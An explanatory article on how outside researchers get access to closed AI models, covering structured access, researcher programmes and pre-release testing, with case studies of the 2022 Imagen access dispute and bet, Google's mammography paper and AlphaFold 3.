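# Outside researchers' access to closed AI systems: individual requests, sign-up processes and the testing of unreleased models

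## Closed AI systems and what outsiders ask for

Many of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems run only on computers controlled by their developers, the companies that train them. The developer decides who may use a system, for how long and under what rules. Outside researchers, who do not work for the developer, therefore need its consent to study the system. Some write to the company and hope for a reply. Others apply through a programme with published conditions, and a few organisations test models before their public release.

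### Models, weights and interfaces

An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The developer sets the weights through a training procedure, which runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

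The public rarely uses an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Outside software can also send inputs to a model and receive its outputs through an API (application programming interface). This lets a researcher use a short program to submit ten thousand questions overnight instead of typing them into a chat window one at a time.

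A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Models commonly called closed vary widely in the access they give outsiders, as four examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show. Google gave outside users no access to its Flamingo model. Midjourney's image generator is available only through the company's own application. Anthropic sold access to Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own examples).

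Researchers can avoid the problem by studying open-weight models, and many do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But researchers can't use an open model to check a company's claims about a particular closed one, and some behaviour appears only in the most capable systems. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and found that limited access had led some to drop work on that kind of behaviour.

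### Why developers keep models closed

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is the standard early example. The company described it in a 2020 preprint, a paper posted publicly before other scientists have reviewed it. OpenAI had eventually published GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3 to itself and sold access through an API, as TechTalks reported. The service began in June 2020 as a free, two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

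OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing its model. The first was that sales would help pay for its research. Another was control. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI quoted its earlier reasoning that harmful uses are hard to predict, and that a company can adjust access to an API but not to a model it has already published.

The safety argument for keeping models closed has a firm basis, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. The commercial argument is just as clear, since training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) links the growing scarcity of information about these products to competition between their makers. Because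 keeping a model closed serves both safety and commercial interests, outsiders who are refused access usually cannot tell which was the reason.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the arrangement and proposed a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, in which the developer tries to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The theory starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file.

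Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of what goes wrong without that separation. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which then let them use it without restriction.

An API gives a developer finer control over how its model is used. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can vet applicants instead of removing medical text from the training data. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor use and block anyone who broke the rules. Keeping the weights on its own servers made these controls harder to bypass.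 A cap on the number of queries can also hinder a user who wants to train a copy on the model's outputs.

Keeping a system closed doesn't have to shut researchers out. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing a model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers might also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model.

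Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with something to sell, and replies that publishing a model gives each user freedom but no say over what others do. Shevlane adds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, including a minimum for outside researchers. This is a good answer only where such a body exists. With GPT-3, OpenAI wrote the rules and judged the applications itself. Two years after Shevlane's chapter appeared, Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, still found developers' access decisions "often ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support".

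### Announced, released and internal models

What an outsider can reasonably ask for depends on whether the developer has announced or released the model. A developer has announced a model once it has told the public about it, perhaps in a preprint or in a system card, the document in which it reports its own and others' tests. These documents usually give scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be given the same test. A developer has released a model only when customers or the public can use it.

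A developer can announce a model months before releasing it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card but did not release the model, as Willison (2026) pointed out the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. About 50 partners got access to find flaws in important software. Everyone else could read the scores but could not check them.

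Companies use other models internally, whether or not they announce them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards than a public one, and may have permission to change code or start training runs. Outsiders learn little about it because no customers or journalists can try it and report problems. Some models are used this way before release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic apparently used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in-house first, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does sensitive work inside the developer, such as AI research, even if the public can also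 use it.

The distinction matters more as the gap in capability between private and public models grows. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models. If developers did stop, even outsiders with the best paid account would not be studying the most advanced models.

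### What outsiders ask for

Outside researchers' requests range from a favour that takes an employee ten minutes to a desk in the developer's office. The table lists these requests roughly in order of how much the developer gives up.

| Request | What the outsider gains | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff run a few inputs | Outputs for cases of the outsider's choosing | Control over settings, and over which outputs staff pass on |
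| Staff run a public benchmark | A score to set beside those of other models | Freedom to follow up a surprising result |
| An account | Direct use, within the terms of service | Knowledge of what happens between input and output |
| Free or cheap use | Experiments too large for a small budget | The same knowledge |
| Early access | Results before the public starts using the model | Often, time |
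| Internal quantities | For example, the probability of each possible next word | An explanation of how training produced them |
| Training data and records | Evidence of how the developer made and tested the model | Assurance that the records are complete |
| A place inside the company | Contact with employees and some internal systems | Whatever the developer holds back |

Even an ordinary account comes with conditions. Employers and police forces have begun to try out AI in interviews, but the terms of some models block academics from testing that use, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). The usual scale of access runs from black-box, where a tester sees only outputs, to white-box, where a tester can see and alter the whole model. The scale doesn't cover training data, logs and company documents, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box".

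AI companies have lately been more receptive to the most demanding requests, at least in words. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Days later OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms.

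### How developers answer

An individual request is a one-off approach that the developer handles at its discretion, under no published rules. Ignoring the request takes the least effort, but the researcher then cannot tell whether the developer rejected it or never read it. A refusal at least makes the decision clear. Sometimes an employee does the researcher a favour by running their inputs or arranging an account.

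When access is by invitation, the developer chooses who gets it. Anthropic picked the first partners for Mythos Preview and then extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Choosing by expertise is quick and limits how many people can use a risky model, but *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that it can miss useful people whom nobody thought to ask.

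A sign-up process stays open to anyone who meets its published conditions. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers with an institutional affiliation, among others, can apply for up to $1,000 of API credit to study the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. The credit lasts twelve months and covers only publicly available models. In July 2026 the company added a far larger scheme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which began with 10,000 places at a limited number of universities, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

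A contract can go further than any of these because it can bind both sides on matters such as secrecy and publication. External evaluators, organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer, have had deeper access than ordinary customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the example of tests that British and American government institutes ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Even so, such access has remained at the developer's discretion.

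Governments can also restrict whom a developer gives access to. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to making the process a long-term default. During the weeks the limit was in place, an outside researcher would have needed the administration's approval as well as OpenAI's.

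### Three purposes

People who ask for access want different things from it, and a generous answer to one of them may be useless to another.

Some outsiders want to check a published claim, as in the 2022 dispute over Google's image generator Imagen. If a developer claims only that its model can do a certain thing at all, a single output may be enough, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. Some results can be checked without any access to the model. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, for example, and other mathematicians can check the proof itself. A claim about how often a model succeeds is harder to check, because it takes many attempts on the same version, and versions change. Michaelov and colleagues note that on one test of recognising prime numbers, the March 2023 and June 2023 versions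 of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in performance by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

Finding dangers is more open-ended, because testers do not know beforehand which inputs will matter. They need to be free to try thousands of inputs, some of which look like misuse, so giving staff a list of questions to run is not enough. They may also need a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Timing also matters, because a warning is most useful before release. The scheme in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore separates access to the model, information about it and time for testing. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that sending inputs and reading outputs was enough for many evaluations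 at the time, though the researchers they interviewed wanted to do more than test behaviour.

The last group wants the model for its own research. A chemist who uses a model to draft a grant application or suggest a hypothesis needs little more than a good account. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* is aimed at people like this. An account is less useful to a scientist who studies language models themselves, because the product may add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of these from the model's own. A doctor who wants to know how sure the model is of a diagnosis cannot find out by asking it, since the confidence expressed in its answer may not match the probabilities it computes. Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models altogether for work on a model's internal mechanisms.

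Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would let sufficiently trusted researchers see output probabilities, fine-tune the model, keep using an old version after a new one appears, and compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

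## The 2022 dispute over access to Google's Imagen

In May 2022 Google announced Imagen, a system that generates pictures from written descriptions, but did not release its code or a public demo. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked for access and got no answer. Scott Alexander, a blogger, asked around for someone to run five descriptions through Imagen and eventually got the pictures. The two then argued publicly about whether Google had favoured some people over others and about what the pictures proved.

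### Google's claim and its reasons for withholding the model

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Imagen, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, Imagen starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the text. A language model trained only on text first turns the description into numbers. One network then draws a picture 64 pixels square, and two more enlarge it to 1,024 pixels square. The team found that enlarging the language model improved the results more than enlarging the image model did, and credited Imagen with "a deep level of language understanding".

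The Google researchers' main evidence was DrawBench, a set of 200 descriptions that they wrote or collected, some of them from a critical paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that Marcus had co-written. Human raters saw eight pictures from each of two models and chose the set that fitted the text better. They preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 and three other models. But a model can win such a comparison while getting most descriptions wrong, if the other model does worse. On ordinary photo captions, raters gave Imagen's pictures 91.4 out of 100 for matching the text, against 91.9 for the real photographs. That is an impressive absolute score, but everyday captions mostly describe likely scenes, where a model can often get the arrangement right from the nouns alone.

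Google's team itself needed help from OpenAI researchers to make the comparison. In the paper's acknowledgements, the team thanked three of them for permission to use DALL-E 2 samples and for supplying images from an older model, GLIDE.

Saharia and colleagues gave several reasons for not releasing Imagen. People could use it for harassment or misinformation. Part of its training data came from a public collection in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team's checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing them at work. The researchers promised to explore a "framework for responsible externalization" that would weigh the value of outside auditing against the risks of open access, and Google Research repeated the promise on the project's web page.

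### Marcus's requests and Thrush's offer

Marcus had argued for decades that neural networks are weak at compositionality, the ability to work out what a sentence means from its words and how they fit together. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words, so a system that only picks out the words cannot tell them apart.

About a week after the announcement, Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, pointed to four Imagen pictures that should have shown a horse on an astronaut's back, but none did. A Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, then found a wording that worked. Marcus inferred that since Imagen could draw the scene, its failure on the plain request must lie in how it connected language to pictures. He also cited a Berkeley laboratory that had persuaded a member of the Imagen team to run a prompt describing stacked coloured blocks. The picture lacked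 the grey cube and had a blue cube where the blue cylinder should have been. Marcus admitted that his analysis might be wrong, since he had only the paper and other people's examples to go on.

Marcus (2022) wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that by September he had repeatedly asked Google to give the scientific community access to Imagen and had received no reply. Tristan Thrush, the lead author of a benchmark called Winoground, had publicly offered to help Google run it on Imagen, but almost four months later he had not heard back either.

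*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built to test the ability in dispute. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model under test scores how well each caption fits each picture. It passes the text test on an example if it scores the right caption above the wrong one for both pictures, and the image test if it scores the right picture above the wrong one for both captions. It passes the group test if it passes both of these tests.

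Random scoring passes the text test and the image test a quarter of the time each. It passes the group test one time in six, because both correct pairings must score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in only 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores. People recruited online passed 89.5% of examples on the text test and 85.5% on the group test. The best model passed 38% on the text test, and no model reached chance level on the image or group test.

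Marcus described Winoground as having 1,600 items, but that is the number of pairings, half of them deliberately wrong. The effective sample is 400 examples, each with one pass or fail per test, which is still 80 times the size of Alexander's. The benchmark also tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites findings that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. Researchers have kept using it, most recently in *DEPICT* (2026).

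Marcus wrote that Google could easily try the test, without mentioning a practical obstacle. Winoground tests whether a model can match pictures with captions, but Imagen only generates pictures. Google could have had Imagen draw all 800 captions and paid people to judge the results, or found a way to get a matching score from the model. Either was feasible for a company of Google's size, but would have taken more work than running a notebook.

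### The bet and the five prompts

Alexander became interested when he tried to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2 and found that it muddled any scene with several parts. He predicted that a few months of research would solve most of these problems. A reader using the name Vitor replied that the problems came from something fundamental that such systems lack, and offered to bet.

In *My Bet*, Alexander explained why he had accepted. Marcus had published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 had failed to answer correctly. Alexander put nine of them to a recent version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He expected image models to improve in the same way, but acknowledged that Marcus might still be right about some deeper deficiency.

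The two agreed on five prompts, as the instructions typed into a generator are called:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
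- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image model either could access and collect ten pictures for each. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten pictures was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes to win. If neither had access to a closed model, the terms allowed them to "convince someone else who has access to help us".

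In September 2022, without waiting until 2025, Alexander reported in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that someone at Google had run the prompts with the company's permission. Imagen would not draw people, so the prompts used robots instead, but they still triggered its safety filter surprisingly often. Alexander gave Imagen three passes out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. PARTI, a second Google model, got two, and would have got a third if the eleventh picture had counted. DALL-E 2 and the new open model Stable Diffusion got none. Alexander judged the farmer, shown as a robot in a small hat, leniently because a robot farmer was not part of the original bet.

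Alexander did not say that Imagen had mastered compositionality. He called the result "some evidence" that ordinary progress and larger models would be enough.

### The charge of favouritism

Marcus was appalled that Google had, by his account, ignored sceptical scientists and "granted exclusive access to a friendly journalist" who could be relied on to get excited. He thought publishing the Imagen paper obliged Google to let others check it, and he guessed that the company had already tried Winoground privately, failed, and kept quiet.

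Alexander replied that Google had no part in any such plan. He said he had gone around "begging" for someone to run his prompts, and that one employee got permission from their bosses and ran them exactly as written. He was grateful that Google would sometimes help amateurs who sent unsolicited requests, and said that accusing it of deception in return "burns their willingness to do that". Marcus printed the reply under his essay and added that Google had not extended the same courtesy to him or to Thrush.

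The evidence favours Alexander's account of Google's motives. He made the request, he needed three months to find a willing employee, and nothing suggests that Google sought a sympathetic writer. But Marcus was right about the outcome. Managers approved five prompts that Alexander, an optimist with a reader at Google, had written himself, while an offer from the team behind the relevant benchmark went unanswered. Google was not alone in this, as Alexander had earlier thanked OpenAI for access to its tools and noted, with some bafflement, that Marcus said OpenAI had refused him.

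The only evidence for the guess about a secret failure is Google's silence. In the comments on the essay, a machine-learning researcher suggested that Google was afraid of misuse and lawsuits. Marcus replied that a fear of misuse could not explain why Google did not run the test itself and publish the result. This was his best argument, because Google's stated reasons were all for not releasing the model. The researcher conceded the point but offered a more mundane explanation, that there are far more benchmarks than anyone has time to run and Google's staff had other priorities. Even so, the researcher thought that outsiders who care about an experiment should be able to run it themselves, perhaps by applying for time on a model as astronomers do for a telescope.

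### The raters and the retraction

Vitor did not concede, and many of Alexander's readers thought the pictures were wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, gave them to his professional raters. The company first showed some raters the pictures without the prompts and asked what they saw. This was a useful check, because people who know what a picture should contain tend to find it there. None of the descriptions the company published mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail, or a farmer or cathedral in the basketball picture.

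Ten raters then judged each picture against its prompt. Only the cat picture clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture because they disagreed about whether a globe near the animal's rear was a bell. When twenty raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the same prompts, they preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two. This was a much narrower lead than Alexander had found, with three passes for Imagen and none for DALL-E 2. Surge AI acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper versions in which the lipstick was visible.

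Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) repeated the exercise in January 2024 with two newer models. Midjourney failed on all fifty pictures, and DALL·E 3 passed two prompts.

| Prompt | Imagen, Alexander's verdict (2022) | Imagen, Surge AI's raters (2022) | DALL-E 3, correct pictures out of ten (2024) |
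|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Cat in top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 |
| Llama with bell | Pass | Split | 0 |
| Fox with lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Farmer with basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 |

### The arithmetic of ten tries

Vitor realised soon after making the bet that counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy. Suppose a model gets each picture right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A prompt passes if at least one of its ten pictures is right, which happens with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. The chance that at least three of the five prompts pass is then 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

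A model that gets one picture in ten right has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing each prompt in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. With only one try per prompt, its chance of winning would be less than 1%.

| Chance that a picture is right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one picture per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
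| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The odds of the bet are even if a model gets about 7% of pictures right. Above 30%, the bet hardly distinguishes a mediocre model from an excellent one.

Real models are more likely to succeed on some prompts than on others. In Chen's counts, DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%. If that rate had applied to each of the five prompts, it would have had a more than 99% chance of winning the bet. But nine of the eleven correct pictures were cats in top hats, and DALL-E 3 lost. The 0.77 therefore shows how generous the rule is, but does not estimate Imagen's own odds. Under the rule, the farmer, right in two of ten pictures, also counts as much as the cat, right in nine.

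Marcus raised some of these problems in 2022. He also made a comparison to coin tosses, where five heads in a row happen by luck one time in 32 and prove little about the coin. That comparison is too harsh, because a coin lands heads half the time by chance, while a generator that ignored sentence structure would seldom put a bell on a llama's tail. His stronger objection was that Alexander had tried several models and then celebrated the best.

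The five relayed prompts could show that Imagen was able to draw a particular scene at least once. If Marcus had claimed that no such system could ever put the hat on the cat, Imagen's picture would have refuted him. But five prompts were too few to show how often Imagen got such scenes right. Even if three passes in five had stood, a standard confidence interval for the pass rate on similar prompts would have run from about 15% to 95%. A run of failures is also limited evidence, because a model that gets a scene right a quarter of the time will still miss it on all ten attempts in about one batch out of eighteen.

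The size of the test was only part of the problem. A researcher with direct access could have followed up the cat picture immediately by asking for a cat looking at a robot in a top hat. If the hat had stayed on the cat, that would have suggested that the first success came more from a tendency to put hats on cats than from parsing the prompt's grammar. Alexander would have had to ask for another favour each time he wanted to run such a check. He also couldn't use the bet's original prompts because the filter ruled out people, and he had to trust the employee to show him every picture, though there is no sign that any were left out.

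### What Google published later

A method for running a diffusion model on a matching test appeared in March 2023, six months after the dispute. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) described it in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. The method relies on the fact that diffusion models learn to remove noise with the help of a caption. The researchers added random noise to a picture and had the model predict that noise, once with each of the two captions. The right caption should make the prediction more accurate. Because the error varies widely from one trial to the next, they averaged it over many trials, using the same noise for both captions so that only the words differed. They took the caption with the smaller average error as the model's choice.

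Stable Diffusion passed 38.5% of Winoground's text tests with this method, compared with 33% for the better of two standard matching models and 89.5% for people. On examples that swap verbs, adjectives or prepositions, it passed 29.2%, not far above chance. Li and colleagues expected Imagen to be a better classifier because it has a stronger language model, but they could not check because Google had not published it. Pictures passed on by an employee would not have been enough, because the method needs the model's prediction errors.

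Researchers inside Google had access to Imagen. In the same month, Clark and Jaini (2023) applied a similar method to it in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. They used computer-generated pictures of two simple objects, with 1,000 examples per task. For each picture, the model chose between a true description and one that mixed up the objects' properties, so guessing would score 50%.

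Imagen did well when the descriptions covered both objects. It chose correctly between "a small sphere and a large cube" and the reverse 99% of the time, and it was perfect on shape and colour. When the descriptions covered only one object, it scored 66% and 73% on two shape-and-colour tasks and close to chance on every task that involved size or position. Clark and Jaini noticed that it often picked the colour of the larger object, whichever shape the text named. CLIP, a widely used matching model, scored near 50% on every task.

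This supports a modest version of Google's original claim. Imagen connected properties to objects in a way that CLIP could not, but it could not reliably tell which of two objects was on the left, so "deep" was a generous description. The evidence was much better than anything Marcus or Alexander had in 2022, though it did not include a Winoground score.

For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google had human raters compare the new model with its competitors on DrawBench and on prompts from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a public benchmark that other researchers had designed to test compositional generation. Outside researchers interested in compositionality mostly studied models they could download. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), for example, examines three versions of Stable Diffusion.

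The public first got limited access to Imagen some weeks after the dispute. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) reported that on 2 November 2022 Google previewed two demos for AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying out experimental AI. One generated imaginary cities and the other generated monsters. People had to join a waiting list and could not log in until Google emailed them, according to Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing*. Gizmodo described the permitted uses as extremely limited. Users could not request a picture of a horse riding an astronaut. Fuller access came with later versions. In 2025 Google announced that Imagen 4 was generally available through an API, according to the *'Google Imagen' directory*.

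### The settlement

By late 2024 people outside Google were running the five prompts on Imagen 3. Alexander thought one set of pictures deserved three passes, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that it got all five right on the first try. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Alexander and Vitor had named as judge, decided that the basketball was red enough under the picture's yellow tint and agreed that Alexander had won, so Vitor owed him $100.

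Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes correct "by coincidence". He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite combine the lipsticked fox, the basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and the raven with its key in a single picture.

The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed mastery of compositionality, which Alexander's opening sentence had implied. He objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained on them, deliberately or not, and that success on a few prompts does not establish a general ability. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in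 a row.

The second objection is sound, and Alexander's own hard prompt supports it. The first is possible, but one of Marcus's tests weakens it. He asked GPT-4o for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. The scene was new but much like those in the bet, and the model drew it correctly, which memorised answers to five old prompts would not explain.

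Marcus collected half a dozen such failures in less than an hour, this time without having to ask anyone for access. He then offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

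## Whether publishing a result obliges a company to let others test it

Marcus thought Google owed scientists access to Imagen because it had published a paper about the model. Many researchers hold the same principle and urged Google to follow it in two other cases, one about breast cancer screening and the other about the shapes of proteins.

### The argument

The argument's first premise is that people have reason to believe a scientific result, even if they never repeat the experiment themselves, because others could repeat it and expose a mistake. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) held that scientific progress depends on independent researchers being able to scrutinise a study, reproduce its main results with its materials and build on them.

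Its second premise is that a company seeks this kind of belief when it presents a result as a paper. Marcus made this point in *The Sparks of AGI?* (2023) about papers from OpenAI and Microsoft that praised GPT-4's abilities but revealed nothing about its design or training data. The companies had formatted their work as science, with graphs, tables and abstracts. Marcus did not expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but he would not give the company scientific credit for a secret advance.

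The conclusion is that the company owes others a means of checking its result. The premises support only the weaker claim that a company cannot fairly have both the credit and the secrecy. It could still keep the secrecy by giving up the credit, and some critics would accept that. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay for the biochemists' society ASBMB, suggested that Google DeepMind could have announced its protein model in a blog post, as OpenAI had done with its video generator Sora.

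Marcus also argued that the public needs to know about systems that could give fatal medical advice or lure people into crime. This argument applies equally to a company that published nothing, so it is a case for regulation and does not depend on the paper.

The argument doesn't define what counts as a means of checking, which could be the code, the weights, a website with a daily limit or an employee who runs other people's tests. Google's critics and its researchers disagreed about this in 2020.

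### Breast screening, 2020

In January 2020 a Google team led by Scott Mayer McKinney published a paper in *Nature* about a system that looks for cancer in mammograms. The team reported that the system outperformed radiologists in specific settings. They did not release the code, saying it relied too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, but said the written description would let others rebuild the system with public software.

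Haibe-Kains and colleagues found gaps in that description. The system combined three neural networks, and for two of them the paper omitted the number of passes through the training data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. It also left out the settings for the random changes the team made to the training images. If an outsider had rebuilt the system and got worse results, nobody could have told whether Google's result was wrong or the outsider had guessed the settings badly.

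Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed several ways to make the work easier to check. Google could publish the code even if it would not run elsewhere. If the scans had to stay private, the team could list the model's prediction for each case beside the correct answer, so that others could redo the statistics. At a minimum, they argued, a few trained, independent investigators should be able to see the data and verify the analysis. They submitted the critique on 1 February 2020, but *Nature* did not publish it until 14 October.

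McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They noted that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets and that another group had already published results on it. They still declined to release the code, writing that most of it built on software Google had already made public and that much of the rest was "of scant scientific value". They also withheld the model, because regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, the law on liability was unsettled, and the weights might reveal information about the patients. They added that medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture".

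These are good reasons for not making the model publicly downloadable. They are much weaker reasons for withholding a list of predictions and diagnoses, and the reply did not address the suggestion to share one. Outsiders got a better description of how to build the system but not the system itself, so they could test Google's method but not the accuracy of the model in the paper.

### AlphaFold 3, 2024

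AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The company made the code of AlphaFold 2 public in 2021. AlphaFold 3, described in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper came without code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day.

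Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, could not run the model. He repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Dunbrack and others wrote a protest letter, which more than 1,000 scientists signed, as GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported.

The website let researchers check the model, but only in a limited way. At ten predictions a day, a researcher would need fifty days to try the model on 500 known structures. The website also restricted which small molecules users could enter. The letter objected that users could not try new drug-like molecules, although predictions for these were among the paper's central claims. Researchers could not have tested that claim on the website even with more time.

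*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity and ethics when it decides whether authors may withhold code. If they may, it asks for alternatives that reviewers also see, such as pseudocode, an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language. The protesters expected that turning the outline into a working program would take months. The Retraction Watch article reminded some readers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's unreleased chess program, which enthusiasts had rebuilt from its published description. One reader thought the copy was clearly weaker than the original, and another replied that the copy had since overtaken it. Either way, a copy's strength is weak evidence of whether the original was as good as its makers reported.

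Biosecurity may not have been DeepMind's own reason, since the ASBMB essay found no explicit statement from the company that it was. A commercial motive is more likely, because the terms ruled out commercial use and DeepMind had built the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same owner.

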